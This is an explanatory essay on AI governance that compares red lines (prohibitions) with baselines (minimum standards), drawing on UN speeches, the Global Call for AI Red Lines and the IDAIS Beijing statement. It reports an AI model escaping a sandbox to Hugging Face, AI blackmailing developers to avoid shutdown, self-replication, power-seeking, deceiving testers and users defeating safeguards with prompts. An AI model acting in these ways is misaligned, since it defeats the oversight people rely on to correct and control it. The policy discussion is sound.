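# Red lines and baselines in AI governance: what prohibitions and minimum standards each demand, and where the debate stands

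## What a red line and a baseline each require

Governments, AI companies and campaign groups have proposed two kinds of rule for artificial intelligence (AI). A red line is a prohibition on a specified use, behaviour or capability of AI, whatever its benefits. A baseline is a minimum standard that developers must meet to build and sell a system. It can require them to test the system, disclose how they manage risk and report serious failures to an authority. Both kinds of rule already appear in national laws, company policies and international declarations. The dispute is over which of them states should agree on, and whether that agreement should be legally binding.

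The idea of red lines for AI comes from arms control and human rights law. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable as a category, so states should prohibit the weapons instead of trying to manage them. In 2019 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, urged a prohibition on AI systems that fail to comply with human rights norms. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge*, her call influenced UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which rejects mass surveillance and social scoring. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights group, argues that red lines only apply to AI what human rights law already requires, which is that states restrict practices nobody can show to be necessary, proportionate and lawful.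 The two traditions do not fit together perfectly, because a weapons ban allows no balancing, whereas proportionality is a balancing test that a practice may fail in one setting and pass in another.

Baselines are closer to product safety law. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common baselines" on 6 July 2026, in his speech opening the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). That September, the co-leads of the Dialogue's work on safety, Costa Rica's science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Partnership on AI head Rebecca Finlay, gave details in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). They wrote that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. They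 also called for incidents to be monitored and reported after release. They want the UN to assemble a "common reference baseline for safety" from existing texts, including the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the UNESCO recommendation. Since the UNESCO text contains prohibitions, a baseline assembled this way could include a few red lines.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A use red line restricts what people do with AI. A behaviour red line restricts what an AI system does, even when a user tells it to. A capability red line restricts what a system can do.

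Advocates have written the ban on sexual images of children as all three kinds of red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society article on the OECD's AI policy website, treats it as a use red line. A system might be able to produce such images, but nobody is allowed to create or use them. Guterres phrased it as a behaviour red line, under which no company should allow its AI to generate them. Some participants at the Athens Roundtable, an expert meeting held in London in December 2025, went further and called for a capability red line. They demanded that publicly deployed advanced systems "must not be able to" generate the material, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

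The enforcement a state needs depends on what it bans. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of ban in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Use bans require policing conduct, and capability bans require evaluating systems before anything has gone wrong. Outcome bans, which forbid a harmful result regardless of design or intent, depend on incident reporting and liability. None of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a developer of frontier systems, meaning systems at or near the most capable of their time. The jurisdictions' prohibitions address uses nearly four times as often as capabilities, and Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement there waits until harm has occurred.

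### Timing, proof and penalties

A red line specifies something that must not happen, while a baseline specifies work the developer must do. Suppose a careful company tests its model and publishes its safety plan, but the model still helps a user do something terrible. The company has complied with a typical baseline, provided it reports the incident, but it has broken a red line on the model's behaviour.

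People do not always observe this difference when they use the two terms. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation. A threshold is a measurable value at which a duty or a ban begins to apply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists that statement among its examples of red lines. But if a developer may cross a threshold once it has added safeguards, the rule is a baseline.

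Either kind of rule can apply before a company builds a system, before it releases the system, or while people are using it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the earliest stage at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that the systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bans on particular uses apply last, once someone has misused a system. Baseline proposals often focus on the moment of release. In a discussion of children's safety recorded by The Future Society, this focus seemed too narrow because harm builds up over many interactions and a model's behaviour can change after release. The discussion's recommendation was compulsory monitoring for systems with many users.

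The burden of proof depends heavily on whether a red line prohibits a use of AI or a behaviour of the system itself. To enforce a use ban, an authority normally has to prove that a person did the forbidden thing, as with any other offence. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would reverse this for behaviour. Once policymakers had defined the line precisely enough to test, the developer would have to show in advance, with high confidence, that its system will not cross it, and redesign the system if it could not. This follows the approach used in nuclear power, where an operator has to prove that the chance of failure is extraordinarily low before it starts the plant. The article concedes that developers "probably" cannot do this for many systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Nobody can reliably trace why such a model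 gives a particular answer, and determined users keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards.

A baseline also puts the burden on the developer, but a lighter one, such as providing test results, publishing a plan or filing a report on time. A red line with a reversed burden of proof could therefore keep products off the market that a baseline would allow. Whether that is a flaw or the purpose depends on how large one thinks the danger is.

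The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight others, says that forbidden uses would bring penalties after the fact. For forbidden behaviours it also proposes design requirements beforehand, with fines, liability and automatic shutdown among the possible responses to a violation. Penalties alone are inadequate if a breach could cause an irreversible loss of human control. A breach of a baseline is often easier to put right, because the developer can run the missing test or file the missing report and stay off the market until it has done so. Sanctions could still be severe. Under one scheme that The Future Society describes, licensed private certifiers would check models against safety limits set by governments, and a developer that failed could lose its licence to operate.

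### Binding or voluntary, broad or narrow

Red lines and baselines can each be binding or voluntary. The EU's AI Act contains binding red lines, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that these prohibit practices, not the technology itself. California's Senate Bill 53 is a binding baseline, with duties concerning catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. The Hiroshima code is a voluntary baseline. Japan's representative described it as voluntary on the Dialogue's second day, according to the United Nations' transcript *Thematic discussion 3*. A company can also adopt a red line voluntarily by promising not to release a model that passes some level of danger.

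Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped are legally binding, and that outside the EU, no jurisdiction they studied legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Guterres said in September that voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied will not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

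Baselines also differ in which AI systems they cover. The 2021 UNESCO recommendation applies to AI systems in general. The G7's Hiroshima process of 2023 was, by Schwab and colleagues' account, the first multilateral instrument to cover only the most advanced systems. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) also proposes a framework for frontier systems only, with common testing, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and baseline transparency requirements.

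Costa Rica's proposal at the Dialogue, which Bogantes Zamora called "minimal viable interoperability", had no such limit. It consists of shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and testing in many languages. A baseline with such a limit spares small firms much paperwork, but it does not cover a cheap companion chatbot that runs on a modest model and talks to children all day.

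### Guterres's speech in Geneva

Guterres named four priorities in his July speech: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Prohibitions and minimum standards came under the first two. Capacity covered skills, money and computing power for poorer countries, and transparency covered the environmental footprint of data centres.

On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, but he did not say what the baselines should contain. His red lines concerned only human rights. He said AI must never strip away dignity or entrench discrimination, and that in high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, machines can inform but humans must decide and answer for the result.

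Some of these red lines are easier to apply as law than others. Russell and his co-authors in the World Economic Forum piece want a red line to be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They say discrimination falls short because jurisdictions protect different groups. The requirement that a human make the decision is easier to apply because an inspector can at least ask who made it, but a person who approves whatever the machine recommends would formally satisfy it.

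His list of red lines omits biological weapons and loss of control, which dominate many other lists. It also omits lethal autonomous weapons, machines that select and kill people without human control, although they were the one thing he wanted international law to ban. He raised them separately near the end of the speech because the Dialogue deals with civilian AI.

His AI Child Safety Pledge, which he placed under safety, mixes the two kinds of rule. It has three parts:

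- No company should deploy a system that children can reach without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. This is a baseline.
- No company should allow its AI to generate sexual images of children. This is a red line, and a reporting duty comes attached, since every company must also detect, report and remove such images.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support. This is a minimum standard for behaviour.

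Combining a ban with testing makes sense. Nobody can list in advance every conversation that might harm a child, so systems have to be tested for that risk, but images of child abuse are never acceptable and can be banned outright. The pledge is voluntary and covers any AI system a child can access, whether or not it is a frontier system.

Guterres made the baseline more specific in November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that his "common foundation for AI safety" included common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted states to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*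 (2026). He also repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### One risk, two drafts

Take the risk that an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon. A behaviour red line, adapted from the wording in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, might read:

> No developer may make available an AI system that gives an unauthorised user detailed, actionable help with making a biological weapon, however the user words the request.

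A baseline built from the elements that Bogantes Zamora and Finlay list, with a provision for safeguards added, might read:

> A developer may release a frontier system only after an independent evaluator has measured how much the system improves a non-expert's ability to make a biological weapon, and found that either the result is below the agreed threshold or the developer's safeguards work. The developer must publish its safety protocol and report serious misuse to the authority.

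To enforce the red line after release, a regulator would have to show that the system produced the answer, that the user had no authorisation, and that the help was detailed and actionable. It would not have to show that anyone built a weapon or that the developer had been careless. The third element is the hardest to show because, as Russell and his co-authors observe, what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A paragraph that is useless to a virologist could be decisive for a beginner. If the law also required the developer to prove safety in advance, the regulator would only have to find a gap in the developer's safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe for a given purpose.

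The regulator would enforce the baseline mostly by checking records. It would have to show that no independent test took place, that the developer released the system despite a bad result, or that the developer withheld a report. It would not need to show that the model ever gave dangerous help, but it could do little to a developer whose model passed the test and then helped a poisoner. The baseline's effectiveness therefore depends on the quality of the test. In its discussion of manipulation, The Future Society describes one suitable design, the uplift study, which compares what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI, and what the AI achieves by itself.

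A red line and a baseline can differ by a single clause. Removing the words about safeguards from the second draft would turn it into a capability red line, because no developer could then release a system above the threshold.

Xinhua reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed a red line on use at the Security Council meeting, in the form of a narrow agreement prohibiting the use of AI to develop biological weapons. To enforce it, a regulator, or more likely a prosecutor, would have to prove what a person did and intended. States should find such an agreement comparatively easy to sign, since the Biological Weapons Convention already outlaws the weapons. On its own, it would add little to that ban, because someone prepared to start an epidemic is unlikely to obey a rule about software. Amodei paired the proposal with systems for evaluation and for verification,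 which means one party checking that another is keeping a rule.

### Four positions

Many people, including Guterres and Amodei, want some red lines and some baselines, so the positions below differ mainly on which rules should come first and how legally binding they should be.

Those who put prohibitions first argue that some harms cannot be undone and that states should agree on what is forbidden before refining other rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Those who put standards first would start with testing, disclosure and incident reporting, where countries can build on existing texts, and use the resulting evidence to decide where a ban is needed. A combined approach would ban a short list of things outright and hold everything else to minimum standards.

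The remaining position rejects binding international rules of either kind. Schwab and colleagues test the argument of the analyst Anton Leicht, who holds that international instruments cannot bind a United States government that treats sovereignty over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. He thinks other countries would do better to govern how AI models are deployed.

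## The case for putting prohibitions first

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has made this case to the widest audience. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations, and the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

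The signatories do not usually appear on the same list. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton signed as individuals. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The campaign also counts 11 former heads of state and ministers, though former leaders cannot commit their states.

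The statement, only a few paragraphs long, warns of risks ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and that people will find advanced systems much harder to control in the future. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Under this proposal, the lines would build on existing frameworks and company commitments, and hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

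The website's suggested next steps fall well short of an agreement with working enforcement. It proposes that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could start talks on a binding treaty. The organisers attribute the urgency to the pace of the technology, citing a forecast from Google DeepMind's 2024 safety evaluations that AI would probably be able to copy itself across the internet by about 2027.

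The statement names no specific red line for states to adopt. The website gives examples, from nuclear launch decisions to sexual images of children, but the campaign endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". The organisers also chose their words to keep the coalition broad. A reader of CeSIA's announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red Lines signed by Nobel laureates*, regretted that the text never mentions extinction. The organisers replied that the word would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They had settled instead on the loss of "meaningful human control", which they regard as the step before most of the worst outcomes.

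### Harms that nobody can undo

Two groups argue for prohibitions first, and they start from different worries. One fears a catastrophe. It includes Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was a lead organiser of the Call. Their main argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause harms that nobody could repair, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control.
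2. Fines, lawsuits and prison sentences follow the harm, so for these harms they come too late.
3. Nobody can show that more capable systems will not cause them.

Supporters of putting prohibitions first argue that states should forbid the most dangerous AI systems and uses before anything goes wrong. Bengio told UN News in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that people have learned to handle powerful technologies partly by making mistakes with them, and that they may not get that chance with AI.

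A LessWrong reader argued that the need for treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was fairly obvious because states could see what those weapons did. Without similar evidence about AI, the reader worried, governments could hesitate while the damage accumulates, as they have with climate change.

The three premises show that some rule has to apply before the harm, but a compulsory test before release would also meet that requirement. A prohibition needs the further premise that no available test or safeguard is reliable enough. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* supplies it, arguing that developers probably cannot prove that today's language models will stay within the lines. The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose dangers testers cannot rule out, and weaker where safeguards have a good record. It also depends on how likely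 one thinks a catastrophe is, since a ban has drawbacks too, and someone who puts the chance close to zero will not want to accept them.

### Rights that benefits cannot buy

The other group starts from human rights. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, spoke for it on 7 September 2026 in his opening statement to the Human Rights Council, *HRC63* (2026). He said he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He called an AI system "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines. He also asked for independent verification.

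A week later he wrote in an open letter to governments and AI companies that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (AFP in the Jamaica Observer, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*, 2026). He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and said no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

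In the letter, Türk states the premise that distinguishes the rights argument, that no one should have to surrender their human rights "in exchange for claims of technological progress". Global Partners Digital adds a second premise, that better design or oversight can reduce some harms, but no safeguard is sufficient when the harm is inherent in what a system is for. One example is social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens on their conduct. It does harm by working as intended, so making it more accurate would not help. If people should not have to give up their rights for progress, and a system's purpose inherently violates those rights, states should ban the system however large its benefits.

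This argument has an advantage over the argument from catastrophe because it does not depend on a forecast. A person can object to a police force tracking every face in a city without estimating when AI will become uncontrollable.

This argument is difficult to apply because many rights allow trade-offs, through the proportionality test on which Global Partners Digital itself relies. To justify a complete ban on recognising faces in public, an advocate has to show that the practice fails that test every time, even when the police are looking for an abducted child. This is easy enough to show for social scoring but much harder for policing, where the advocate may have to argue instead that governments cannot be trusted to keep to the exceptions.

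In Tech Policy Press, Christabel Randolph and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy make a more practical argument, that regulators routinely ban ordinary products. The US consumer safety agency banned lawn darts in 1988 after they had caused just a few deaths, and the Food and Drug Administration later banned powdered medical gloves. Randolph and Rotenberg also argue that an impact assessment has no real consequence unless it can end in "no go", as environmental assessments can. A UN resolution backed by the United States already calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law.

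Türk wants red lines as a minimum, alongside many other measures, so he less clearly supports putting bans *first*. In the letter he asked the states that host frontier companies to require reports of serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to mandate human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for the harm it may do to people and acts on what it finds. These are all baselines. His office's report of June 2026 also centres on due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. When he spoke to UN News (2026) at the AI summit in New Delhi in February, he named inequity, bias and discrimination as the main risks and impact assessment as the remedy.

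### Where the two lists would differ

People who fear catastrophe mostly want to restrict what AI systems do or can do, so their rules would apply to developers. Human rights advocates mostly want to restrict how those systems are used, and many of their rules would apply to police forces, ministries and employers.

Global Partners Digital wants to ban predictive policing, in which software forecasts who will commit a crime. Someone concerned only with irreversible catastrophe has little reason to put it on an international list of prohibitions, because a city can switch the software off and compensate the people it wronged. The catastrophe argument does support banning a model that can copy itself to other computers without permission, even before the model has hurt anyone. A human rights lawyer would find it harder to make a case for that ban because there is no victim yet, though Türk's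 letter does treat unchecked AI development as a threat to the right to life.

The lists overlap in places. In his September speech, Türk joined calls to urgently prohibit weapons that can kill without human involvement, after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians. The Universal Guidelines for AI, an earlier initiative of Rotenberg's circle, forbid secret profiling and social scoring and require operators to shut down any system that humans no longer control.

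The Global Call's examples come from both lists. This helped recruit signatories, but it postpones an argument about priorities. A government that watches its citizens closely might readily ban self-replicating AI but refuse to give up surveillance. A government with leading domestic AI companies might do the opposite.

### What rival states can agree on

States want different things from AI, including economic growth, military advantage and control over information. The campaign claims they can leave these differences unsettled and still agree on a short list of disasters to avoid. On its website, it calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Russell argues for an agreement by comparing the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, according to Faggella's summary of their interview, *Stuart Russell*. Each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would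 be better off if both held back. Russell thinks that governments must set enforceable red lines, and that coordination might begin with principles everyone accepts before moving to harder problems.

Some evidence supports the claim. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The campaign held six workshops in five countries in the six months after its launch, and reports that the same six areas of risk came up in all of them. At one of these, the Athens Roundtable, The Future Society encouraged 76 experts from 16 countries to identify risks that nobody should ever permit.

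This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who attend a workshop on red lines are more likely to want them than a foreign ministry is. It is also easier to agree that cyberattacks are an area of concern than to agree on which hacking tools no state may build. The nuclear agreement is similarly limited as evidence, because neither government had much to gain from giving launch authority to a machine, so they gave up little by making the promise. A ban on something that one of them badly wants would be a better test.

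The campaign also appeals to history. Its announcement on LessWrong cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals could cooperate at the height of the Cold War. A reader objected that the convention had no means of verification, and that the Soviet Union massively expanded its secret weapons programme immediately after signing. The organisers answered that they knew this and had therefore written verification and enforcement into the Call.

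The website now also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is a much better precedent, although a model's dangerous abilities are harder to measure than a quantity of nerve gas.

Another precedent is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and campaign groups achieved without the largest military powers, but it fits AI badly. The Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar told UN News that frontier developers are basically concentrated in the United States and China. If both countries stayed out of a treaty, it would bind hardly anyone who builds frontier systems, though it could still restrict how other countries use them.

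### Rules that people can recognise

Russell also argues that bans are easier to write than standards. He told reporters in Hong Kong that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what it means for it to be safe (Gu, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, 2025). But people can write down a few things they definitely do not want the systems to do. This is a good argument against a law that simply demands "safe" AI. It is weaker against a baseline that tells developers which tests to run, because such a rule does not need a complete definition of safety either.

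A short ban also makes a breach easier to condemn. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fifteen US state attorneys general demanded that the evidence be preserved, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). If states had already agreed that no model may leave its test environment, any government could have called this a violation on the day OpenAI confirmed it. The company could still have disputed the facts, but it could not easily have excused the breach as a normal part of research.

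### Promises that companies can withdraw

At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies pledged to set out thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately mitigated it. CeSIA objects that each company chooses its own thresholds. A developer can set its threshold too high or set none, which puts more careful companies at a competitive disadvantage. The campaign quotes OpenAI's published policy of halting development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI can change that policy.

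The campaign counts it as progress that Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their employers to uphold the same limits. The episode shows that a company can keep to a red line under pressure, but also how much depends on that company, because a customer it refuses can try a competitor. The Institute for Human Rights and Business raised this problem in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It wants any international arrangement to settle what leverage exists when major AI companies decline to take part or comply.

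These arguments support binding rules in general, not bans in particular. In September 2026 a coalition of American groups used the same reasoning in a letter to US Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The coalition wrote that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. It asked for mandatory safety standards set by government and compulsory independent audits, both of which are baselines.

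### Are vague bans only symbolic?

The Call names no red lines, so a sceptic can say that it commits nobody to anything. The examples on the website do not fully answer this objection. One LessWrong reader complained that the bans on self-replication and on systems that nobody can switch off might cover harmless software, such as programs that solve problems by copying and varying candidate answers. Another asked what a ban on self-improvement would forbid, when AI companies already use AI to write code and run evaluations. If the rule only required human approval, a person could approve the machine's decisions without checking them, and the research would hardly slow down.

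Supporters reply that red lines can be made more precise with work. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes marking where a behaviour is definitely acceptable and where it is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between. It concedes that this is easier for self-replication than for "power-seeking". Specialist bodies can do some of the drafting. In March 2026, for example, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban began listing ways to misuse AI in its field. Supporters also think a symbolic prohibition can be useful, and cite the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which they believe established a global norm.

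These replies are a reasonable defence of red lines that nobody has written yet. They are a weaker defence of the Call itself, because a government could endorse all of it and change nothing at home. The sceptics will have been right if the eventual red lines are as general as the Call.

### Does a ban approve whatever it leaves out?

A list of prohibitions can suggest that everything else is allowed, and lawyers and companies often read lists this way. A developer whose product is not on the list could tell customers that the world's governments had considered the dangers of AI and had no objection to its product. Legislators who passed the list might feel that they had dealt with AI and move on.

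A list of red lines need not imply legal permission for whatever it leaves out. Global Partners Digital distinguishes reducible harms from inherent ones. If a red line marks a harm that no safeguard can cure, then leaving a system off the list means only that safeguards might work, and somebody still has to require them. Human rights law would also still apply. Randolph and Rotenberg's examples support the same conclusion. Nobody took the ban on lawn darts as an endorsement of every other toy, and American regulators can ban a dangerous product while also requiring extensive safety tests for every car. Treaty drafters could remove any doubt by adding a sentence that says omission is not permission.

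The political part is harder to answer, partly because supporters emphasize how little they want to ban. The campaign promises that red lines will allow "safe innovation to continue". Gabriel Wang of the group AI4NGO argues similarly in a CIVICUS interview, *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. This is a sensible way to win over a wary finance ministry, but it encourages people to assume that anything not on the list is safe.

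A minimum standard can also become a maximum. The American coalition feared this when it urged Congress, in its letter to the Senate, not to eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards. An international list of bans would carry the same risk if governments used it to replace stricter national rules, so the wording that protects national law may matter as much as the list.

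## Prohibitions proposed in international forums

Governments have agreed on very few prohibitions on AI. In 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement is legally binding. A Council of Europe treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it only requires them to consider bans. Scientists and campaign groups have proposed longer and more detailed lists of prohibitions, which have no legal force.

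### Social scoring and mass surveillance

In November 2021, UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in Paris. The text states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", according to Computer Weekly's *UNESCO member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. When states write rules against these practices, they must also ensure that a human being always bears ultimate responsibility, and they must never give an AI system legal personality.

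Both are use red lines, and the sentence says nothing about what a company may build or sell.

*UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (IPS, 2021) reported that states can apply the recommendation on a "voluntary" basis, and that UNESCO's 193 members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. Some governments therefore endorsed a rule that they were already breaking, or at least that outsiders thought they were breaking. This is easy to do because the rule does not define when watching people becomes mass surveillance. A government can say that its cameras look only for wanted criminals, although the software has to scan every passing face to find them.

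The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* treats the UNESCO text as a prohibition that all 193 members have adopted. All 193 did adopt it, but calling it a prohibition overstates the words "should not". The text's main effect so far may be on later drafting. A group within UNESCO's civil-society network has spent months refining further candidates for red lines.

### A duty to consider bans

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention requires each party to assess whether uses of AI that may be incompatible with human rights standards need a moratorium (a temporary ban), a permanent ban or some other measure, but it does not itself ban any particular use.

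This duty is procedural, so a government that studied live face recognition, considered a ban and decided against it would have complied. A critic could not rely much on the convention's explanatory report, because it is not an authoritative interpretation. Campaigners could still invoke the duty against a party that never considered a ban, since that party would be in breach.

Parties can also choose whether to apply the convention's provisions directly to private companies or take other measures that respect their international obligations. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces the treaty's handling of public authorities and private firms to the setting in which states negotiated it.

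The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (June 2025) set out the case for the EU to join. Joining would probably change little in the EU, because its AI Act already bans some practices.

The UN human rights office has recommended that states refrain from deploying AI in policing, border control, welfare and the military, or prohibit it, wherever they cannot effectively mitigate the risks, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The recommendation is not binding, but it is stricter than the convention, under which an unacceptable risk leads only to an assessment.

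### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This red line on AI use is the only one on which the two leading AI powers have explicitly agreed. It is a statement by the two leaders, with no treaty or inspectors.

The statement is also narrower than campaigners suggest. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of a ban on delegating launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, and describes this as a principle the two countries have already accepted, but they accepted only the part about launch authority. The statement does not stop either military from using AI to interpret radar signals, assess an enemy's intentions or recommend a response.

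Participants at the Athens Roundtable warned that AI in these supporting roles could shorten the time for a decision so much that human oversight disappears in practice, even though a person still gives the order, The Future Society reported. As a red line, they proposed an international ban on any AI system capable of launching a nuclear weapon by itself. Because the ban covers capability, a state would break it by building such a system, whatever its leaders promised about using it. But the ban would not give leaders more time to decide when AI only advises them.

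A non-binding UN General Assembly resolution in late 2025 addressed the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

### The five Beijing red lines

The most influential list from scientists is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior researchers from China and the West, and they agreed the statement in Beijing in March 2024. It contains five red lines:

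- AI systems must not be capable of copying or improving themselves unless a human explicitly approves and helps. The ban covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
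- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other four lines.

The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception are capability red lines, and the line on power is a behaviour red line. The weapons line is also closest to a behaviour red line, but a tester would have to judge it by its effect on the user.

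Several of these would be hard to write into a treaty. "Unduly" doesn't specify how much power is acceptable. An AI agent that rents extra computers to finish a job has increased its power, but its owner may approve. The weapons line refers to two conventions that bind states, so software cannot violate them. A drafter would have to write instead that no developer may supply a system that helps someone do what the conventions forbid.

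Enforcing the other red lines depends on the one against deception, because regulators learn little from a safety test if the system can hide what it would do. The deception red line is also the hardest to check, since a model that reliably deceived its testers would presumably pass a test for deception too.

Besides prohibitions, the scientists asked governments to require registration of AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Under their proposal, developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists also wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The registration duty and the audits are baselines. Without them, nobody would know which systems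 to check against the red lines.

The statement has no legal force, and its signatories called the list incomplete. The Global Call has since listed the statement's red line on copying and improvement as an example.

### The Global Call's ten examples

The campaign's website gives ten examples of red lines without endorsing any. It classes six as uses:

- delegating nuclear launch or other critical command decisions to AI;
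- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- AI systems that deceive people into believing they are talking to a human;
- generating sexual images of children, or drawing minors into hidden or manipulative interactions;
- persuasion beyond the level of human experts, when someone uses it to manipulate large populations.

It classes the other four as behaviours:

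- the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure;
- deploying systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- systems capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation;
- systems that nobody can immediately shut down if humans lose control of them.

The website defines behaviours as what AI systems "can do", so most of these four are capability bans. The distinction affects when a ban applies. The last two would apply while a company was developing a system, whereas the weapons example would apply from deployment.

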